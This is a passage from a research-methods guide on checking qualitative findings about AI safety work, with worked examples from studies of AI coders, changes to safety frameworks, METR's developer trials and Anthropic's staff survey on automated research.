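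Researchers still need such checks when two AI coders debate their disagreements. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, Kim and Mitchell (2026) tested these debates on learning dialogues, court cases, interview answers and medical abstracts. The AI coders were more accurate with shorter codebooks and, surprisingly, when their debates were intense and unresolved. A researcher who reviews only the passages on which AI coders disagree may therefore miss errors in passages they agreed on immediately.

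### 710 safety commitments and four rounds of coding

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a September 2026 study of company documents, checked its AI coding much more thoroughly. It investigated whether leading AI companies disclose changes to their published safety frameworks, which set out how they will test models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. The study traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. For each commitment, the coder had to decide whether it had changed materially, in which direction, and whether the company's own account of the revision had announced the change, partly announced it or left it out.

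Claude helped with the first round of coding. Zhu then reviewed 244 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45 led to one correction. Next, the same model coded all 710 rows three more times without seeing the earlier codes. Zhu re-examined the 249 rows on which any of these runs disagreed with the existing codes, and new sessions of the model recoded those rows blind. Finally, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each comparison, with the last column limited to changes for which the company had published an account:

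| Comparison | Material change? | Direction or type of change | Announced, partly or not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three repeated runs with one another | 0.92–0.94 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Repeated runs with the final codes | 0.94–0.95 | 0.91–0.92 | 0.70–0.71 |
| Blind recoding of 249 disputed rows with Zhu's re-examined codes | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Two other Claude models with the final codes | 0.94 and 1.00 | 0.92 and 0.92 | 0.59 and 0.60 |
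| Those two models with each other | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The 0.43 is low mostly because of the correction for chance. The blind recoding matched Zhu's decision on 93% of the disputed rows, but nearly all of those rows were material changes, so a coder who always answered "material" would have matched about as often. The 0.59 and 0.60 are more serious. They fall below Krippendorff's limit for tentative conclusions, and they come from only 33 commitments, so the true agreement could be much higher or lower.

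Zhu found that companies' accounts did not clearly identify 64% of material changes. This strict measure includes partly announced changes, while a lenient measure that counts only changes left out completely gives 30%. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. On the strict measure, companies did not clearly identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

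The repeated runs and the blind recoding lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, but they lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, so the earlier lenient figure considerably overstated the problem. The other two Claude models gave strict rates of 52% and 55% on their sample, close to the 58% from Zhu's codes for the same commitments.

The finding that companies are quieter about weakening their commitments is less secure than the finding that most changes weaken commitments, which rests on codes with much higher agreement. The first finding almost disappears on the lenient measure (33% against 30%), so it depends on the boundary between "announced" and "partly announced", where nearly all of the two models' disagreements with Zhu fell.

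Zhu calls the lack of an independent human coder the study's most consequential limitation. Zhu wrote the codebook, settled the disputes and knew the hypothesis, and every other coder was a Claude model. Some of the frameworks came from Anthropic, Claude's developer. A person, or at least a model from another company, would have been a more independent second coder.

### Why AI coders may share errors

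Two models from the same company may have had similar training on much of the same data, so they can misread a passage in the same way. Shared errors like these raise the agreement score while making the agreement less trustworthy. For example, if two coders each get 10% of yes-or-no decisions wrong and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of the passages, and about 1% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If they make half of their mistakes on the same passages, they agree on 90%, and nearly 6% of those answers are wrong.

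Models from different companies can also make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. This agreement was only about two percentage points higher for models from the same company, and about seven points higher in a larger set of 349 models. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Switching to another company's model is worthwhile, but it may help less than expected.

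Repeated runs of one model are an even weaker check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which models answered each difficult science question 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of its cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. The model is now old, and exam questions differ from interview passages, so this error rate won't apply to interview coding. But a current model could still repeat a misunderstanding of the codebook in every run.

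In Zhu's study, no one re-examined the 461 rows on which all three runs matched the existing codes, although Zhu had read some of them individually earlier. If the model had made the same mistake in every round, that mistake would be among those rows. A researcher with limited time should therefore have a person code a random sample that includes undisputed passages.

### Contrary cases, outside colleagues and a dated record

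Two coders can apply a theme consistently even if it is a poor explanation. To test the theme "release dates determine how deep testing goes", the researcher should look for evaluators who finished every test despite an approaching launch, and for those who cut tests short with no launch planned. If the evaluators who finished had agreed on a minimum testing period before the company set the date, the theme would need narrowing to launches without such an agreement. If many tests ended early with no launch planned, a shortage of staff or computing power might explain more than the release date.

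The person who came up with a theme has the least reason to look for exceptions, so someone else should search too. An AI model could help by listing every passage that might contradict the theme. A person can discard irrelevant passages in minutes, but finding one that everybody overlooked may require rereading all 20 transcripts. Neither a person nor a model can find an exception if the interviewer only asked about tests that went wrong.

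A colleague from outside the project can question assumptions that the whole team shares. Someone who has never worked in AI safety, for example, might ask why everyone assumes that longer testing is better. For the literature review behind their coding system, Kim and Mitchell asked an outside qualitative researcher with a doctorate in sociology to assess their codebook independently against all 118 papers. In a study of evaluators, the outside colleague could read three transcripts before seeing the themes, write down her own explanation and then compare it with the draft. She would have to accept the same confidentiality rules as the team.

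Researchers should also keep a dated record of their decisions. For *Workplace-based learning opportunities in a South African family medicine training programme*, the researchers recorded what they decided, when and why, including how they grouped codes and renamed themes. An entry in the study of evaluators might read, "12 March: counted 'fewer test runs than planned' under the release-date theme because participants blamed the launch for both. Count rises from 4 to 9." Readers could then see that the count rose because the researcher broadened the definition, and whether she did so before or after she knew the result. Zhu published the codes from each stage of the analysis, so outsiders can see how far the lenient rate fell.

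A record of decisions is much less useful if nobody can return to the interviews. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) had an AI model interview software practitioners and students and write summaries that included "possible codes". The researchers received 66 summaries but did not systematically collect the full conversations or test whether the summaries were faithful. A second coder could check how someone had coded a summary but not whether the model had left out an important answer. If researchers have promised to delete the transcripts, as Field and colleagues did, any second coding has to happen before the deletion.

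### How a false answer passes every check

McDonald and colleagues distinguish reliability, which means getting the same answer again, from validity, which means getting the correct answer. The checks above mainly test whether the analysis is repeatable and careful, and they can't show whether a participant's account is true.

Suppose an evaluator says, "I'm not proud of this, but we stopped after eight days because of the launch." She sounds candid and believes what she says, but she has confused this test with another. Her team stopped this one because it had used up its computing budget. Two coders would both apply the code "test cut short before release", and an AI model would probably do the same and quote her accurately. A search for contrary cases would find nothing if nobody else in the sample had worked on that test. An outside colleague would have no reason to doubt her, and the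 record of decisions would show that the researcher had followed her own rules.

Her mistake might even improve the agreement score, because coders seldom disagree about such a plain sentence. If another evaluator truthfully said that the launch "was part of it, but it's complicated", the coders could easily disagree about whether the code applies. The researcher would need evidence from outside the interview to discover the first evaluator's mistake, such as the test log or a teammate's account.

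## Comparing findings with documents, behaviour and new respondents

The evaluator who blamed a launch for stopping a test was wrong, because the test stopped when her team used up its computing budget. A dated test log could have corrected her account. Checking one source against another in this way is called triangulation, after the surveyor's method of locating a distant point by sighting it from two places. The second source helps only if it can go wrong in different ways from the first. If a colleague fills in the log at the end of the month by asking the evaluator what happened, the log will repeat her mistake.

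Even an accurate log is incomplete. It might record that testing stopped on day eight with no money left, but not whether managers would have found more if the launch had been later.

### Datasets and papers

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues based their questions about red teaming on participants' published work, to discourage idealised answers. They searched Hugging Face and Papers with Code, two websites where researchers share datasets and code, and identified 107 suitable people. They recorded each person's dataset and paper, with download and citation counts. They then invited 76 people, starting with the most visible. Of the 22 who took part, twelve had created datasets and ten had reused existing ones.

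An interviewer who has read the dataset can ask, for example, why it contains only single questions rather than longer conversations. Some answers are also easy to check in the public files, such as one participant's claim that most of the harmful requests in the BeaverTails dataset were rewordings of one another. But the paper doesn't report how many answers conflicted with the published work, so it provides no estimate of how often red teamers idealise or misremember what they did.

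A few details suggest where a systematic comparison would have helped. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues report that 19 participants worked on single questions to a model and three on longer conversations. Another participant, not counted among those three, said his team had a paper on conversational red teaming. Reading that paper would show whether the count should be four. The participant table also lists one person as a reuser of datasets, although that person's team had collected forum discussions itself.

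Participants' backgrounds fit poorly with one of the study's explanations. According to the paper, people trained in reinforcement learning (teaching a model by trial and error) saw red teaming as a search for successful attacks, while people from language processing saw it as detecting unacceptable content. Twenty participants took the "search" view and two took the "detection" view. Of these 22, 14 described their expertise as language models or language processing, so at least 12 of those 14 took the view that the paper attributes to reinforcement learning. Expertise is not quite the same as training, but the table gives little support to the idea that training determined the view.

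Published work can mislead too. A paper usually presents the method that worked and omits those that failed. If a participant rereads her paper before the interview, she may repeat its account, and the agreement between the two then adds no evidence. Choosing people by their public datasets also favours work that companies are willing to release. Only 19 of the 107 datasets and repositories came from industry alone.

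A published evaluation report could confirm that a test described by one of the 20 evaluators took place, but it would rarely explain why the test ended. Similarly, Zhu's comparison of safety frameworks can show changes in what companies promise, but not whether their staff keep those promises.

### Who writes papers with whom

Publication records can help check whether researchers work across disciplines. Most evidence of such collaboration is self-reported, as in the survey by Bo and colleagues. None of the 22 red teamers interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reported working with experts from outside computer science on red teaming, although one had worked with biologists on drug discovery.

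Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they kept the 6,442 that matched safety or ethics keywords and that a language model classified as relevant. They labelled a paper "safety" if all its matching keywords came from the safety list, "ethics" if all came from the ethics list, and "mixed" otherwise. They labelled authors in the same way, based on their papers.

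Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same camp, either safety or ethics. They also found that authors from different camps were further apart in the co-author network than chance would predict. Of the pairs with one author from each camp, 16.9% were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the camp labels at random.

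The 83.1% figure seems to leave out mixed authors, or to assign each of them to one side, although they made up 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and are the people most likely to connect the two fields. The paper also reports that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations stayed within their own group. All three percentages are consistent with a calculation that includes only collaborations within safety (about 47% of the total), within ethics (36%) and between the two (17%).

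Some co-authors' labels would also match by chance, as two coders' labels would. With these proportions, about 51% of collaborations would stay within one group even if authors chose each other at random, so the separation is real but smaller than the 83% figure suggests.

The evidence that a small elite connects the two fields is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration exists because some authors have many more co-authors than others, whatever they write about.

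A publication record can also appear to contradict a truthful answer. A technical researcher may consult a sociologist every week for a year and thank her in the acknowledgements, but a co-authorship network would not show this. Conversely, two co-authors on a 20-author paper may never have spoken to each other.

More seriously, the labels describe topics rather than disciplines. If a psychologist and a programmer write about deceptive AI, the analysis counts both as safety authors and treats their collaboration as work within one group. It therefore can't test whether technical researchers work with social scientists. A better check would compare each survey respondent's answers, with their consent, to the departments of the co-authors on their last five papers.

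### A survey built from interviews

Researchers can follow a few interviews with a survey to see whether what they found holds in a larger group. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* studies people who build products on models that others have trained. In the latest version, the researchers interviewed 18 developers and analysed 16 of the interviews. They then surveyed 86 people and examined 874 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. Most downstream developers are not AI safety practitioners, but studies of AI safety staff could use the same design.

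The interviewers asked developers about their "considerations regarding AI safety". One developer thought of model answers that broke local laws or caused offence. Another listed stolen data, racist output, bugs in copied code, invented facts and users getting around a model's safeguards. A third mainly thought of privacy and invented facts.

The researchers concluded that developers naturally understand AI safety as a set of concrete technical failures. But when participants brought up carbon emissions or superintelligence replacing humans, the interviewers steered them back to technical failures. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. If it happened only once or twice, the conclusion is probably sound, but if it happened in half the interviews, the narrow meaning of "AI safety" may partly come from the interviewers.

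The researchers turned the interview themes into survey questions, such as how important it is to reduce the risk of users behaving irresponsibly with the software. The average rating for each of the eight concerns was between 4.2 and 4.6 out of 5. This shows that developers who weren't interviewed consider these concerns important when asked, but not that these are their main concerns, because the survey had no questions about superintelligence or carbon emissions.

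The questions about practices had a similar limit. To keep the survey short, the researchers included only practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, so the survey could not show whether a practice that was rare among the 16 interviewees was common elsewhere. If interviewers steer people away from a subject, a survey based on the interview themes will also omit it. A larger sample will make the results for the included subjects more precise, but it will not fill in the missing one.

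The survey ratings did not always match how often interviewees raised a concern. Harmful or biased output came up in 13 of the 16 interviews, more than any other concern, but survey respondents gave it the second-lowest rating (4.24). Only five interviewees mentioned risks in the data used to train the original model, but respondents rated these risks third highest (4.52). The differences in ratings are small, but they are another reason not to treat the number of mentions as a measure of importance.

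In the survey, 96% of respondents considered it very or extremely important to check the original training data, but only 0.5% of incidents in the incident database fell into this category. Unreliable models accounted for 50.3%. Developers may worry too much about data, or the database may understate its role, because a journalist can report that a chatbot produced racist answers without knowing what was in its training data.

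The database also covers different systems from the ones the developers worked on. About 20% of its entries involved safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars, compared with 9.3% of the survey respondents' projects. Because the researchers sorted the incidents into the eight categories from the interviews, the database was also unlikely to reveal a missing category.

A better survey would begin with an open question and then mix the interview themes with concerns from other sources, including any the interviewers had discouraged. A survey of evaluators could ask, "What most limited your last evaluation?" before mentioning release dates. If most respondents wrote "too few staff", the researchers would need to revise the theme about release dates, even if the same people later agreed that deadlines matter.

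### Timing the work

People can misjudge their own work even when they have just finished it. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers who completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by about 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI (95% interval, 2% to 39%).

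The slowdown is a historical result, because developers in the trial mostly used models such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7, which are several generations old. One participant, commenting on *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, found the result plausible for that time and that kind of task, but worried that people would read more into it. The participant had also become less confident in the feeling of being sped up by AI. For interview studies, the most important part of the result is that sincere, experienced developers were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

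METR then began a larger experiment to see how the effect was changing, but could not get reliable results. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) attributes this partly to developers who had come to depend on AI and would not do tasks without it, which the control condition required. Developers from the original trial now seemed to finish tasks in 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in 4% less, but both confidence intervals include a slowdown. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI.

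Missing tasks can bias an experiment, as missing people can bias a survey. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, saving her 20% of her time overall. If she leaves three of the four tasks on which AI helps out of the experiment, the measured saving will be only about 7%. METR concluded that by late 2025 AI had probably sped developers up, but it could not tell by how much.

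Timing also measures only what the experiment records. Some developers now run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long any single task took. A faster task may also be less useful. An experiment could time evaluators as they analyse test results with AI, but someone would still have to check whether the analysis was right.

### Asking a company's own staff

AI companies also treat their employees' opinions as evidence about risk. Anthropic publishes system cards, which describe its models' abilities and risks, and separate risk reports. In these documents, it considers whether a model could do the work of an AI researcher.

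Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that they could no longer settle whether it met a capability threshold. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven people said this was unlikely, and five gave other answers. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then said that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

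In the published summary of its original review, METR (2026) objected that this wording counted a missing answer as a negative one. One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. The accurate result was that 15 people considered the model unlikely to meet the threshold and one gave no direct answer.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also points out that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each saw a 45% chance of automated research would all have ticked "unlikely", although a chance that high would be alarming. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

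The framing may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stricter safeguards, and the introduction said that staff's answers would help to rule this level in or out. The most important question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months.

The follow-up was also one-sided, because Anthropic contacted only the five employees who had given worrying answers. If any of the 11 reassuring answers were also based on a misunderstanding, nobody would have found out. Asking all 16 employees to explain their answers, preferably through someone outside the company, would have avoided this. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

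METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of this model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this judgement largely on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a risky field of science. The survey's conclusion was probably right, but the survey did not provide enough evidence for it.

In staff surveys, employees also estimate how much more productive AI makes them. For Opus 4.6, the 16 employees' estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%. If only one of them answered 700%, the mean for the other 15 was about 115%, so a single answer can change the mean considerably. According to a discussion on LessWrong, another Anthropic system card gave a median of double the productivity and a mean of more than triple. One user in that discussion, wunan, did not believe the figures because METR's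 trial had found that people overestimate how much AI helps them. That is a fair reason for doubt, but METR studied open-source developers in early 2025, and its result can't establish the size, or even the direction, of an error among Anthropic's staff a year later.

### Checking staff opinions against company records

Company records avoid some of the problems of self-report, but they also need interpretation. Thomas Kwa of METR used the amount of code Anthropic produced to estimate how much faster its researchers were working. If coding took half of the researchers' time before AI and code output has since risen eightfold, a standard economic formula gives a 2.8-fold speed-up, the square root of eight. Not all of his colleagues at METR agreed with the assumptions.

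The result depends on how far extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Suppose every research project needs fixed amounts of coding and of other work, and that each used to take half of the researchers' time. Even if coding became instant, researchers could complete at most twice as many projects, which would need twice as much code. If they produced eight times as much code, at least three quarters of it would be unneeded. Records of code output could therefore be accurate but still a poor measure of the pace of research.

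Public documents can be just as hard to interpret. In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider who compared staff interviews with only the public version would have missed how uncertain the company was.

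METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more than a staff survey. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. The team also reviewed employee surveys, the performance of released and unreleased models, the computing power used for training, and staffing data.

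Computing records can test whether Anthropic's models were improving faster only because the company was training them on more computers. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Interviews alone probably could not have established this, because few employees would know the company's total computing power and those who did might not be free to share it.

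METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The main measurement, a combined score on many tests, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR said the difference might arise because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

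The evidence for why progress sped up is less direct. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Records can show that models improved faster while staff were using more AI, but establishing that the AI use caused the faster improvement takes further argument. The assessment is also more informative about tasks with clear answers than about research that is hard to score.

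Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. That is much better than no disclosure, but readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that, by METR's own account, could often plausibly be read in several ways.

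### New respondents in Vietnam

Researchers can also take their findings to people they haven't interviewed. *A methodological assessment and reflection on member checking* describes how researchers did this in a conservation study at Pù Mát National Park in Vietnam. In 2023, they collected data from 109 participants about pressures that might lead local people to break conservation rules. In late 2024, they held 18 sessions with 88 people: 72 villagers, nine park employees and seven people from charities or a university.

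Of the 88 people in this member check, 52 (59%) had not taken part in the project before, including all ten in one village. The paper's table wrongly gives the share of newcomers as 46%. That figure is the average of the percentages for the table's 11 groups, so it gives a single university researcher as much weight as a village with 13 participants.

A new respondent can say whether a pressure exists in her own work or organisation, but she can't say whether the researchers correctly understood what another participant told them in 2023, because she wasn't there. Her agreement is evidence that the finding applies more widely, not that the researchers understood the original participants. Her disagreement doesn't show that they misunderstood them either, since a participant's team may have been short of money even if hers never was.

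In the village sessions, the researchers showed people pictures of the pressures, ordered by how often each had come up in the earlier data, and asked them to rearrange the pictures by importance. The villagers changed the order and added new examples. The researchers suggested that the earlier order was less reliable because officials had been present and participants did not yet know the team well. This is plausible, but the order may also have changed because people were now ranking by importance rather than frequency, because many of them had not taken part before, or because at least a year had passed. Comparing the newcomers' rankings with those of returning participants would help to show which of these changes mattered.

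In Vietnam, new respondents were more cautious than people who already knew the team, so their silence about illegal hunting is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Village heads recruited the villagers, and the park chose which of its staff attended. The new respondents also saw the findings before giving their own views, which may have made them more likely to agree.

According to the paper, agreement from newcomers supports applying the findings to other communities with similar problems. But the newcomers lived around the park, so their agreement supports this only for communities in that area. Villages near another park may have different rules, incomes and wildlife.

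A study of AI safety staff could use new respondents to fill gaps in its original sample. If most of the 20 evaluators worked for outside organisations, the researcher could recruit 30 more from AI companies and ask each, before presenting any findings, whether a release date had shortened one of their tests in the past year. If 12 said yes, the rate would be 40%, with a 95% interval from about 25% to 58%, which is compatible with the original 9 of 20. The result would be less reassuring if all 30 were friends of the first group. The researcher should also report the two groups separately, because "50 evaluators confirmed the finding" would hide that 30 of them had no chance to check their own words.

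### Choosing a check

"9 of 20 evaluators said that release schedules limited their testing" can stand for five claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that can test it | Evidence that can't |
|---|---|---|
| The nine evaluators said these words | The recordings | A survey of other evaluators |
| They meant what the researcher understood | Their own clarification, helped by papers or notes from the time | New respondents |
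| Nine of the 20 reported the same problem | A second coder, and the same question put to all 20 | Agreement from one participant |
| Evaluators in general have this problem | A follow-up survey or new respondents from outside the first network | More coding of the same interviews |
| Teams test less when a release is close | Dated test logs, staffing records and budgets | The opinions of more evaluators |

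Some sources cover two rows. For example, an evaluator's notes from launch week may help her recall what she meant and also record when testing stopped. A researcher with little time should start with the claim that readers are most likely to act on. In a policy brief about rushed testing, that is usually the claim that teams test less, so ten test logs may be more useful than ten more interviews.

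Researchers should also check that two sources count the same thing before deciding that they conflict. Suppose a survey finds that 47% of evaluators had a test cut short in the past year, while company logs show that only 10% of tests ended early. Both figures can be accurate, because the first is a share of evaluators and the second is a share of tests. If each evaluator runs six tests a year and every test has a 10% chance of ending early, about 47% of evaluators will have at least one shortened test (1 − 0.9⁶).
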